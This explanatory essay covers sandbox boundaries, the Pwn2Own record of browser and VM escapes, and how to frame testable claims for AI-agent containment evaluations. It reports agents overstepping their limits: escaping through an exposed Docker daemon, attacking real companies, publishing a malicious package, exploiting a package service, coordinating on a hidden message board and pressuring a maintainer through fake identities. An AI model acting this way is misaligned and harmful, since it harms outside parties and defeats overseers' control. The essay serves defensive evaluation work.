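# What the history of sandbox escapes teaches about testing whether AI agents can break containment

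## Sandboxes, escapes and how they are tested

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes and networks the software inside it can reach. Browsers use sandboxes to run code from web pages, cloud companies use them to run customers' programs, and developers now use them to run AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a command shell. A sandbox's boundary is the mechanism meant to stop what is inside from affecting what is outside. An escape occurs when something inside crosses a stated boundary in a way the operator did not permit. It can happen through a software flaw, a wrong setting, or a channel the operator opened for another purpose. In an escape evaluation, testers place an agent in a sandbox to see whether it can, or does, get out.

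Ordinary attackers must first get their code to run on a machine. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that agents skip this step, since operators put them in the sandbox to run code. An escape does not need a hostile user either. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have "helpfully" left a sandbox to finish a task. Most of these boundaries are old, and people were attacking browsers, virtual machines and containers in public well before anyone put an agent inside them.

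### Kinds of boundary

An agent with a shell might be told to fix a program that crashes. It has to read the source code, run a compiler and the program's tests, and perhaps download a library. It should not touch the access keys in the developer's home directory, but it might try to read them anyway, because a comment planted in the code contains an instruction to collect them, or because a key looks like the quickest way around an error. With no sandbox, the shell has all of the developer's rights, so the agent can read the keys.

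Almost everything the agent does on the machine passes through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory, processes and network connections. A program reaches these through system calls, each a request to the kernel for one operation, such as opening a file. A boundary's attack surface is the parts of it that code inside the sandbox can interact with. The *Security Model* of gVisor, a sandbox for containers, says that the most common exploits use bugs behind the system-call interface. Much of the difference between kinds of boundary is in how much of that interface the sandboxed code can still reach.

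A browser splits itself into processes with unequal rights. The renderer, which turns a page's code into what appears on the screen, has almost none. A privileged process called the broker starts the renderer, sets its policy and performs the few permitted actions on its behalf. Chromium is the open-source project behind Chrome, and its design document, *Sandbox*, includes the principle "Assume sandboxed code is malicious code". On Windows, the renderer's access rights let it open almost no existing files, and it cannot start a second process. An agent confined this way could not read the keys, but it also could not run a compiler, so the design is too restrictive for the job as it stands. The split between a confined worker and a trusted supervisor does recur in agent products. The design's weak points are the broker, which has to accept messages from the renderer, and the underlying operating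 system. Chromium's developers concede that on Windows they have no practical way to stop sandboxed code from calling a system service.

A container runs a program on the host's own kernel and uses several kernel features to isolate it. According to the Linux manual page *namespaces(7)*, a namespace wraps a global resource so that the processes inside it appear to have their own isolated copy. Linux has eight types, including those for process numbers, mount points, network devices and user identities. Capabilities divide the powers of "root", the all-powerful administrator account, into separate grants, so that root inside a container can lack the right to load kernel modules, for example. Seccomp filters system calls. The default filter in Docker, a widely used container system, is an allowlist that blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls. Its maintainers revise the list in response to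 attacks and newly found flaws. They block io_uring, an interface for fast input and output, because its flaws have let attackers break out of containers. They also blocked the sockets through which programs use the kernel's cryptographic functions after a flaw there came to light in 2026.

In a container, the example agent would see the project and its own processes, but not the home directory or the keys in it. That holds as long as the settings are right and the kernel has no flaw the agent can exploit through the 250 or more system calls still open to it. Settings matter at least as much as flaws. The Docker daemon, the background service that starts containers, normally runs as root and can share the host's whole file system with a new container, so Docker tells administrators to let only trusted users control it. If an operator leaves the daemon's control channel within the agent's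 reach, the agent can escape without exploiting a bug.

People disagree about how far to trust this arrangement. Docker describes containers as "by default, quite secure", and more so when the processes inside do not run as root. gVisor's developers, who offer an alternative, say that a workload in a container is "only one system call away from host compromise". On seccomp, the kernel's maintainers are closer to the gVisor view. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for people who build sandboxes.

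gVisor puts a second kernel in between. Its central component, the Sentry, is a reimplementation of the Linux system-call interface that runs as an ordinary program. When the agent's compiler requests its own process number, the Sentry supplies one from its own table, and the host's kernel never receives the call. Some requests do need the host, and then the Sentry makes a limited call of its own instead of passing the original through. An exploit for a bug in Linux therefore meets different code, in a language (Go) that rules out many memory errors. To get from the shell to the keys through the kernel, the agent would have to break the Sentry and then the host's kernel, which share no code. The developers list what this leaves open: attacks on the software that launches the container, leaks through the processor's hardware, and anything the operator has already handed to the sandbox. If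 the keys sit in a directory that the operator shared with the agent, gVisor will serve them up like any other file.

A virtual machine has a complete guest kernel, and the processor's hardware separates it from the host. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, handles every exit from guest to host. An agent could become root and take over the guest kernel and still not reach the keys on the host. It could still attack the hypervisor and its supporting programs, particularly the emulated disks, network cards and other devices that the guest uses. MicroVMs reduce the amount of this code. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), the monitor program in Firecracker, Amazon's microVM, had 50,000 lines of code, against more than 1.4 million in QEMU, a traditional equivalent, partly because its engineers left out USB, displays and sound.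 Agache, Brooker and colleagues write in *Firecracker* (2020) that the usual choice was between strong security with high overhead and weaker security with little overhead, and that they built Firecracker to avoid it. gVisor's developers object that virtualisation hardware does not by itself make a sandbox secure, since device code can be more complex than a simple system call. Their objection is sound, although they have a rival product to defend.

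These boundaries do little to control network traffic once the operator allows network access, which the agent may need to download a library. Operators often force all traffic through a proxy, a program outside the agent's control that forwards traffic to approved addresses and refuses the rest. In the example, it would pass a request to the library's download site and block a transfer of the keys to a stranger's server. Anthropic found a gap in this approach with its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, whose proxy had to allow Anthropic's own service. Someone put a file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's access key in the agent's workspace, and the agent uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's account on that service. The agent did this without breaking out of its virtual machine. Anthropic's engineers concluded that approving an address gives the agent access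 to every function the address offers. They also concluded that, across their products, the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor had been dependable, while the proxy they wrote themselves had failed. This is only one company's experience, but it is a reason to count the proxy as part of the boundary.

### Flaws, zero-days and chains

The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as an exploitable flaw in a software, firmware, hardware or service component. The program gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier, called a CVE number, and according to its *About CVE*, each vulnerability has one record. A known vulnerability is one already published, usually with a CVE number and a fix, and it endangers operators who have not installed the fix. An operator's own misconfiguration is generally not a product flaw and gets no number, so a count of CVEs leaves out escapes caused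 by misconfiguration.

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, or for which no fix exists yet. Counts of zero-days depend heavily on who is counting. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at Google, 2026) includes only flaws that someone exploited maliciously before a public patch, and reports 90 for 2025. Contest organisers count flaws that researchers bring to them, which may never have harmed anyone.

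Escaping a sandbox often takes more than one flaw, so attackers use an exploit chain, a sequence of flaws that each get them across one more boundary. Charrier and colleagues describe a chain against Chrome on Android phones that combined a flaw in the renderer, one in a graphics library, which gave control of the browser's graphics process, and one in a kernel driver. The agent in the example starts further along than a web page because it already has code running. If it is in a container, one kernel flaw might be enough for it to escape.

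### Contests and bounties

Much of the public record comes from contests where people break software for money. The best known is Pwn2Own, run by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company Trend Micro that buys vulnerabilities. Under the rules for Berlin in May 2026, contestants register in advance for a named target, which the organisers set up with the latest patches and usually its default configuration. Each contestant has three attempts of ten minutes each, all within half an hour, to run code of their own choosing on the other side of the boundary. For someone who starts inside a virtual machine or a container, that means running code on the host. The vulnerabilities must be new to the vendor and the organisers. The first contestant to succeed on a target wins the prize, and the target is then closed to everyone else. Winners hand over the working exploit and a written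 explanation, which the organisers pass to the vendor.

When the vendor or the organisers already knew of the flaw, the entry is a "collision" and may earn less. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Day Two Results* (Zero Day Initiative, 2026) reports that a team attacking Ollama, a program for running AI models locally, collided on one vulnerability and won $28,000 of a listed $40,000. Another contestant that day could not get an exploit for Firefox's renderer to work in time, and a pair withdrew. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Day Three Results and Master of Pwn* (Childs, 2026) puts the contest's total payout over three days at $1,298,250 for 47 unique zero-days.

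The prize list sets a separate amount for each boundary. Running code in Chrome's renderer alone was worth $75,000, and a full escape from its sandbox $175,000. An escape from Docker's engine was worth $60,000, from Firecracker $100,000 and from Microsoft's Hyper-V $250,000. These amounts are not a reliable scale of difficulty, because sponsors also pay for what they want to see. An escape from KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, was worth only $50,000.

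Two of the contest's rules affect how its results can be used as statistics. The ten minutes are only for demonstrating an exploit, which contestants find beforehand over weeks or months that nobody records. The first success also closes the target, so a product that was broken once might have been broken by three teams if it had stayed open. Bounties also reward successful finds, but without a time limit or an audience. The software's maker or a broker keeps an offer open and pays for valid reports whenever they arrive, but nobody publishes a list of the people who looked and found nothing.

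### Capture the flag

AI evaluators mostly use capture the flag, a format borrowed from human competitions. The organisers hide a string of characters, the flag, where only a successful attacker could read it, and whoever submits the string has solved the task. In SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of container escapes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, the flag is in a file on the host, outside all of the container's namespaces, and only an exact match scores.

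No judge has to decide whether the agent escaped, and the agent cannot earn a point through persuasion. But a match shows only that the agent reached the file, not how it got there. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that one model got out by an unintended path. A miss gives even less information, since an agent that was one command short scores the same as one that never started.

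### Testing the agent and testing the sandbox

Contests like Pwn2Own test whether a product can withstand attackers of proven skill. SandboxEscapeBench instead tests whether an agent can find a way out of a sandbox that is known to be breakable. The designers deliberately include known vulnerabilities or wrong settings, and Marchand and colleagues use a reference script to confirm that each task has a working escape. An agent's score, whether high or low, is therefore not evidence of how secure a well-configured, patched container is.

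An evaluator who tests an agent in a real, patched sandbox knows neither the probability *w* that the sandbox has a weakness the agent could reach, nor the probability *a* that the agent would find and use such a weakness in one trial if it existed. A trial is a single independent run within a fixed budget of tokens, time and tools. The chance of an escape in one trial is *w* × *a*, and the trial gives evidence only about that product. If the evaluator plants a weakness, *w* is 1, so the success rate estimates *a* directly, at least for flaws of the kind planted.

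More trials help up to a point. Take three invented cases:

| Case | *w* | *a* | Chance of an escape in 1 trial | Chance of at least one in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sandbox, mediocre agent | 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 63% |
| Strong sandbox, excellent agent | 0.01 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Weak sandbox, poor agent | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1% |

A hundred failures to escape are strong evidence against the first case, but they don't help distinguish the second from the third. Operators most need to tell those two apart, because a better model or a larger budget would leave the second sandbox about as safe as before but would make escape from the third possible. The calculation also assumes that the agent tries to escape. An agent that hasn't been told to do so may never try in a hundred trials, even if escape would be easy.

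When no escape occurs, the boundary may be sound, the agent may lack the ability or inclination to leave, the budget may be too small, or several of these may be true. The evaluator cannot tell from the trials alone how much each factor contributed. The record of human attackers can help because it provides separate evidence about *w*, showing what happened when skilled people with time and money looked for a way through the same kinds of boundary.

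## Stating the boundary and the claim under test

Before the first trial, an evaluator needs a written claim that the trials could prove wrong. A usable claim has this form: *this agent, with these tools and safeguards, inside this boundary, cannot reach these things within this budget*. "The agent is in a sandbox" is too vague to test because almost any result is compatible with it. If the evaluator leaves part of the claim blank, readers of the result will fill it in, usually generously.

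### A claim for one deployment

Suppose a payroll software company wants a coding agent to fix crashing programs overnight. The agent needs a compiler and sometimes a new library from the internet. The engineers' first attempt at a claim is "The agent runs in an isolated container and has no direct internet access."

This statement commits the engineers to very little, though it sounds reassuring. They don't say what the container isolates the agent from. "No direct access" doesn't rule out indirect routes, and the agent must have at least one to get its libraries. They don't name a model, so the statement would look just as true if they switched to a much more capable one. They give no budget either, so a single ten-minute trial would count as a test. If the agent used the library service to read another team's files, the engineers could still claim that the container had held.

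Their second attempt is longer:

| Part of the claim | What the engineers write |
|---|---|
| Agent | One named version of one model. Up to 20 copies run at once on separate tasks and may not exchange messages. |
| Tools | A command shell, a compiler and the project's tests. No browser. |
| Safeguards | The model vendor's misuse filter is on. Nobody approves commands overnight. |
| Boundary | A container inside its own virtual machine; a firewall that drops all traffic to the outside; and one exception, a package service that fetches libraries from one public site. |
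| Out of reach | (1) Files and processes on the host; (2) the other copies; (3) the package service's settings and passwords; (4) every outside address except the library site; (5) on that site, everything except downloading. |
| Budget | Eight hours and 5 million tokens per trial, over 200 trials. |

The list of what the agent must not reach is the most useful part of the boundary statement. The engineers now treat the package service as part of the boundary, and they restrict what the agent may do on the library site as well as whether it can connect to it.

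The safeguards matter because evaluators often switch them off to measure a model's maximum capability. After a serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in one such test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the system prompt and software of its ordinary product. A test without safeguards may therefore overstate the risk in the payroll company's deployment. That error is tolerable, but a test with safeguards that the deployment lacks would understate the risk.

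Since 2024, two AI developers and the UK's AISI have published accounts of agents that got further than their operators intended during security tests. Together, the accounts cover all three kinds of escape: through a software flaw, a wrong setting and the misuse of a permitted channel.

### Wrong settings

The earliest account is in OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024). A test version of o1-preview, a reasoning model, was working on a capture-the-flag challenge whose target was in another container, which had failed to start because of a bug. While looking for that container, the model found that it could reach the Docker daemon on the host, and it used the daemon to get the flag.

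A wrong setting in the container network had exposed the daemon, which gave the model control over containers on the virtual machine that hosted the test. OpenAI gives no detection time. It says that its evaluation infrastructure stayed secure and did not rely on container isolation or the virtual machine for security. On OpenAI's account, the boundary that mattered was further out, though the system card does not name it. The payroll company's engineers would call the same event an escape, since they put the host's processes out of reach. Both verdicts are defensible, and a reader needs to know which claim the operator had made to choose between them.

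A wrong setting did far more damage in 2026. Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers, supplied Anthropic with environments that were connected to the internet, though both companies believed they were cut off from it. Anthropic's Claude models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular said in a statement quoted by CyberScoop that internet access "was unintentionally made available".

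Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the results of a search through 141,006 runs, which turned up three incidents in six runs:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's invented target. It obtained credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data.
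- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. In roughly an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

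The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July, and only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to look. The two affected organisations it had contacted by the end of July had not noticed anything. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It happened in January, but Anthropic missed it in its first search and found it only in August. OpenAI's models had the same problem at Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of them exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target.

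"No internet access" is a much clearer claim than "isolated", and anyone could have checked it by trying to open an outside page from inside the test machine. Anthropic lists checking every internet path before the start among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. As BTW Media pointed out, the prompt described a restriction that the network did not enforce. For each part of its boundary, the payroll company should record a check made from inside the sandbox, with the date and the name of whoever ran it. This matters most when one company writes the claim and another runs the machines.

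The time budget needs the same care. Anthropic's runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The payroll company's eight-hour limit would have cut every run short, so a pass under that limit would be poor evidence about an agent left running over a weekend.

### A flaw in a permitted service

OpenAI's claim about isolation in its July 2026 incident was similar to the payroll company's first attempt. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its benchmarks ran "in a highly isolated environment", with network access limited to installing packages through a service that it hosted itself. That service, JFrog's Artifactory, fetched software libraries from the internet, so agents with no direct internet access could still reach a program that had it. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, without the misuse filters of its public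 products.

The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package service and made it send requests to outside addresses for them. This was the route that led to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where the agents hoped to find ExploitGym's answers. These are the main dates from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the package service, the first known case. |
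| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there asking other agents for a missing file. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in the service. At around this time, an internal team observes forbidden internet access. |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raises an alert about scanning on the network, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
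| 5 July | After an outage, responders find the administrator-level break-in and take the service offline. |
| 7–8 July | Security evaluations resume on the rebuilt service. Agents are back on the internet the next day. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 19 July | An alert about odd activity in OpenAI's own infrastructure starts the investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face. |

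Detection took 11 days if the count starts on 8 July, and 54 days if it starts with the first internet access in May. Neither figure is quite fair, because OpenAI's staff saw parts of the escape much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the people who led the response on 5 July did not know what the agents' notes to one another meant, or that a message board existed. A list of forbidden events might have helped. If it had included internet access and messages between agents, the team that noticed both in late May would have seen them as a failed claim rather than an oddity in a training run.

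According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access by 13 July, six days before OpenAI's alert. By then the agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets, obtained administrator-level control of a connected cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI's first description was accurate but incomplete. The agents had no direct internet access, and the only approved network use was installing packages. But BTW Media points out that "no direct internet" is not the same as isolation. OpenAI similarly concluded that the restriction was insufficient once agents could reach shared services that had other ways out. Under the payroll company's second claim, an agent that takes over the package service has already failed the test, whether or not it then goes online.

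### A permitted channel used for something else

Part of OpenAI's incident required no flaw. OpenAI had given agents shared credentials for the package service so that they could install software. In May and June, agents used those credentials to leave one another notes. After OpenAI rebuilt the service, agents set up a new message board on it. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, counts about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes that used the board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant these agents to work independently. A claim about what one agent can reach would not have covered them, because an agent with access to the board could build on what the others had found.

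The upload from Claude Cowork's workspace, mentioned earlier, belongs with these notes because the agent used an approved address for a transfer nobody had approved.

AISI's case is the clearest example of this kind. AISI gave its agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker, and it switched off the developers' misuse filters. The agents had to attack a simulated network, called a cyber range, and retrieve a flag. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project and created false identities online to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of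 real-world harm.

No agent broke out of its virtual machine or attacked AISI's own systems, but a rule about permitted use failed. OpenAI, which AISI informed because an OpenAI model took part, says that AISI meant to authorise attacks only on the simulated networks. The prompt identified those networks and listed several systems as off limits. It included no instructions on how the agents could use the internet, and no component enforced the rule. AISI had fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, but not in this one.

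The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff ended every run within about an hour. But the agents had been active for up to three days before the alert, and AISI says it had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran.

The payroll company's fifth entry, which forbids any use of the library site except downloading, is the sort of rule that AISI lacked. It is also the hardest entry to enforce, because forbidden and permitted traffic go to the same address.

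### Whether a wrong setting or a misused channel counts

The organisations involved reject the word "escape" for incidents in which no sandbox was broken. AISI writes that its incident was "not a case of a model escaping" its sandbox. OpenAI says the incident at Irregular did not involve "a sophisticated sandbox escape". Anthropic says Claude never deliberately tried to leave its test environment, although Nolan (2026), reporting the same disclosure for *Fortune*, wrote that the models "broke out".

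An agent that uses an open connection has not broken through any barrier, so the event is not evidence that it could break a hypervisor. An evaluator who counted it as a broken sandbox would overrate the agent and blame a product that worked. "Escape" also suggests that the agent intended to cross a boundary it knew about, but Claude's prompts had told it that it was inside a simulation.

Opus 4.7 got into a real company's production database through an open connection. The company's loss would have been the same if the model had needed a zero-day to get there. The operator's claim about what the agent could reach was false.

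Intention is also a poor basis for a definition because it is so hard to establish. In July, Anthropic said that its models had attacked real systems while believing these were part of the exercise. Its later assessment withdrew that claim as too strong. When researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points within its transcript, with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

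AISI's incident is the weakest fit because AISI had only partly stated its rule about the internet, and an agent can hardly cross a boundary that nobody has stated. However, the prompt did specify which networks were in scope, and they did not include a stranger's software project.

So the objection is right about the agent's ability, but the operator's claim still failed. An evaluator can count every case where the agent reaches something it wasn't permitted to reach as a failure of the claim, and record what kind of case it was. Someone who wants to know whether agents can defeat gVisor or a hypervisor can then exclude the misconfigurations, while someone deciding whether to deploy the agent should include them.

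### What a container-to-host test would have missed

Suppose each of these operators had run a test like SandboxEscapeBench on its real machines beforehand, with a capable agent and the flag on the host.

OpenAI would probably have caught the exposed Docker daemon of 2024, since whoever controls the daemon can usually read the host's files. This assumes that the test ran on the misconfigured machines rather than in a purpose-built laboratory.

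A flag on the host would not have revealed Anthropic and Irregular's problem. The models went out over the network and didn't need the host, so the flag could have stayed unread while the models attacked real companies. AISI would have correctly passed the test because its virtual machines held.

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is a less clear case, because agents also broke out towards the host. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. A container-to-host test might have revealed this weakness. The second agent then tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's outbound network controls stopped it. It got out by exploiting the package service, as other agents had done the day before without control of the virtual machine. On 19 July, agents used a known Linux kernel vulnerability to get from a container to its host,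 but that container ran the package service, so a test of the agents' own containers would not have covered it. OpenAI says this last breakout played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

A container-to-host test would thus have missed both cases of a misused channel, the wrong setting that put Claude online, and the flaws that let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face. Such a test detects flaws and wrong settings only if they lead to the host, so what it misses depends less on the kind of escape than on where the escape leads. A flag on the host would test the first of the five entries on the payroll company's out-of-reach list. The other four need their own signals, such as a marked file in another copy's container, a decoy password in the package service, and a log of every outside address the agents contact and what they send there.

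## The record of escapes from browsers and virtual machines

The payroll company's engineers plan to run their agent in a container inside a virtual machine. Before paying for 200 trials, they can study how skilled people have fared in trying to escape from virtual machines and from browser sandboxes, which attackers have targeted for longer. That history gives them a starting point for estimating *w*, the probability that their boundary has a weakness the agent could reach.

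The fullest public record comes from Pwn2Own, because Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative posts the outcome of every entry. The tables in this section total those outcomes for the spring contests of 2017 to 2026. An attempt is one contestant's entry, which may include up to three tries. A partial win usually means someone had already reported one of the flaws. The tables exclude withdrawn entries because nobody saw those exploits run.

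### Virtual machines at Pwn2Own

| Year | Attempts | Full wins | Partial wins | Failures | Prizes | Targets attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | $205,000 | VMware Workstation |
| 2018 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | $27,000 | VirtualBox |
| 2019 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | $270,000 | VirtualBox, Workstation |
| 2020 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | $40,000 | VirtualBox, Workstation |
| 2021 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $160,000 | Parallels, VirtualBox |
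| 2022 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $40,000 | VirtualBox |
| 2023 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | $240,000 | VirtualBox, Workstation |
| 2024 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | $310,000 | VirtualBox, Workstation, ESXi |
| 2025 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | $492,500 | VirtualBox, ESXi, Workstation |
| 2026 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | $200,000 | ESXi |
| All | 38 | 26 | 5 | 7 | $1,984,500 | |

The prize column overstates what the escapes alone earned. Some winners also exploited a browser before the escape, or the host's Windows kernel after it, and the organisers paid for the whole chain.

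The contest's first virtual machine escapes came on the last day of the 2017 event. *The Results* (Childs, 2017) describes how a team from 360 Security started in Microsoft Edge, took over the Windows kernel and then broke out of VMware Workstation, a program that runs virtual machines on a desktop computer. The demonstration took 90 seconds, and the team wouldn't say exactly how long the research had taken. Later that day a Tencent team also escaped from Workstation. Its task was harder because the guest lacked VMware Tools, the add-on software that links a guest to its host. The year's one failure came the day before, when 360 Security tried to add a VMware escape to an Adobe Flash exploit and did not complete it (Childs, 2017).

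In 2019 Amat Cama and Richard Zhu also escaped from Edge to the host. *Pwn2Own Vancouver 2019* (Childs, 2019) lists one flaw for each boundary they crossed: a type confusion in the browser, a race condition in the Windows kernel and an out-of-bounds write in Workstation. In a type confusion, a program treats one kind of data as another. A race condition depends on the timing of two operations, and an out-of-bounds write puts data outside the memory set aside for it.

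ESXi, VMware's server hypervisor that runs directly on the hardware, took longer to break. *Announcing Pwn2Own Vancouver 2021* (Gorenc, 2021) already offered $150,000 for an escape from it, but nobody tried until 2024, when a team from the security company STAR Labs couldn't get its exploit to work in time. A year later Nguyen Hoang Thach, also of STAR Labs, succeeded with a single integer overflow, a calculation whose result is too big for the space reserved for it. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) calls this a first in Pwn2Own history, and Thach won the full $150,000. Childs reports that Corentin Bayet of REverse Tactics also escaped from ESXi the next day, but won $112,500 because one of the two flaws used had turned up in an earlier entry.

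In 2026 there were again two ESXi attempts. Giuseppe Calì of Summoning Team ran out of time, and Thach won again, earning $200,000. According to Childs, the larger sum included a bonus for running code in a second virtual machine on the same host. That bonus is relevant to the payroll company's claim that the agent cannot reach its other copies. If each copy has its own virtual machine on a shared host, breaking the hypervisor could expose them all.

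VMware (2026) later identified Thach's flaw as an out-of-bounds write in VMXNET3, a virtual network card, and rated it critical. The company released a fix on 29 July, 74 days after the demonstration. Until then, even customers who had installed every available update were running a hypervisor that at least one person knew how to exploit.

The totals for each product look like this:

| Product | Attempts | Full wins | Partial wins | Failures |
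|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualBox | 17 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| VMware Workstation | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Parallels Desktop | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| VMware ESXi | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hyper-V | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pwn2Own results are evidence that weaknesses existed, and sometimes of how many. They don't measure an attacker's odds of escaping, because few people register without an exploit that already works at home. The contest's written rules close a target after its first win, but the organisers have often let later contestants go ahead for less money. Childs (2026), in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*, explains that the prize value falls with each round. The record is therefore more informative than the rules alone would suggest.

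In 2024, four contestants escaped from VirtualBox, Oracle's virtual machine program. *Pwn2Own Vancouver 2024* (Childs, 2024) reports three of these wins, and Childs describes the fourth in a separate report. The four entries used seven flaws in VirtualBox, and no two entries used the same one. This suggests that VirtualBox contained more than a handful of exploitable flaws, since otherwise some of the contestants would probably have found the same ones. Earlier results suggest the same about Parallels, which runs virtual machines on Apple computers. *Pwn2Own 2021* (Childs, 2021) reports that four contestants escaped from it with different flaws and a fifth used one that somebody had already reported.

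Attempts fell from seven in 2025 to two in 2026 mostly because the list of targets changed. VirtualBox and Workstation drew five of the seven attempts in 2025, and the organisers offered neither in 2026. ESXi drew two attempts in both years. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) reports that the organisers also could not fit in everyone who wanted to take part. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026 New Targets and Categories* (2026) announces that they have since limited entry to researchers with past bounties worth at least $15,000. The posts from 2026 on therefore leave out some exploits that existed.

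Failed attempts also need careful interpretation, because a contestant fails if an exploit doesn't work within the allotted tries and time, even when the flaws behind it are real. Childs (2018), in *Pwn2Own 2018*, describes a team whose attack on Apple's Safari browser worked on the fourth try. The rules allow three, so the organisers recorded a failure, then bought the flaws and reported them to Apple. The failed attempt on ESXi in 2024 came from the company whose researcher broke ESXi a year later. Counting all seven failed attempts as cases where the virtual machine held would therefore be too optimistic.

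### Hyper-V, KVM and the missing attempts

The largest prize in Pwn2Own's virtualisation category, $250,000, is for an escape from Microsoft's Hyper-V, and nobody has claimed it. The organisers offered that sum in 2021, 2025 (Zero Day Initiative, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin and Introducing an AI Category*) and 2026. The results for 2017 to 2026 contain no attempt on Hyper-V, and neither *Pwn2Own Berlin* (Childs, 2025) nor *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists a planned one. The 2026 schedule also has no entries for KVM or Firecracker.

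The Hyper-V prize may have gone unclaimed because Hyper-V is so well built that nobody had a working exploit, or because the few people able to win it were busy elsewhere or had a buyer who would pay more. The record of KVM, Linux's own hypervisor, shows that an empty row can be very weak evidence of security.

In May 2026, Pwn2Own offered $50,000 for an escape from KVM, plus another $50,000 for reaching a second virtual machine, but nobody entered that category. Less than two months later, Google paid $250,000 for a KVM flaw nicknamed Januscape, which lets a guest gain root access to its host, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). Hyunwoo Kim, who found the flaw, had won $5,000 at Pwn2Own that May with a different Linux exploit. Anyone who judged KVM's security by the contest alone would have missed Januscape.

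In June 2024, Google opened kvmCTF, a standing programme that pays rewards for attacks on the KVM hypervisor. Under the rules in Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024), a participant books time on a guest machine, the only one on its host, and tries to attack the host from inside. A participant who succeeds gets a flag as proof. The attack must use a zero-day flaw in KVM's own part of the host kernel, so a flaw in the separate programs that emulate disks and network cards would not qualify. A full escape earns $250,000, and partial results earn from $10,000 for a limited memory read to $100,000 for the ability to write anywhere in the host's memory.

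Kim appears to have won the top prize about two years after kvmCTF launched. The exact sum comes from Ars Technica's report. MalwareTips' *16-Year-Old Linux KVM Flaw Lets Guest VMs Escape to Host* confirms that Kim submitted the exploit to kvmCTF, but mentions only that the programme pays "up to" that amount. Kim has published code that crashes the host but has withheld the exploit that takes control of it. The flaw was in the code KVM uses to track a guest's memory, and it went unnoticed for roughly 16 years. It can be exploited on both Intel and AMD processors.

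Kim also reported a second KVM escape in 2026, according to *Zapscape*, a post on the security blog The CyberSec Guru. The blog is a much weaker source than Google or VMware, so the second case deserves less weight. Even one KVM escape matters to users of microVMs such as Firecracker, though. Firecracker leaves out most of the emulated devices that a guest could attack, but it still relies on KVM, and removing devices doesn't protect against a flaw in KVM itself.

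### Browser sandboxes at Pwn2Own

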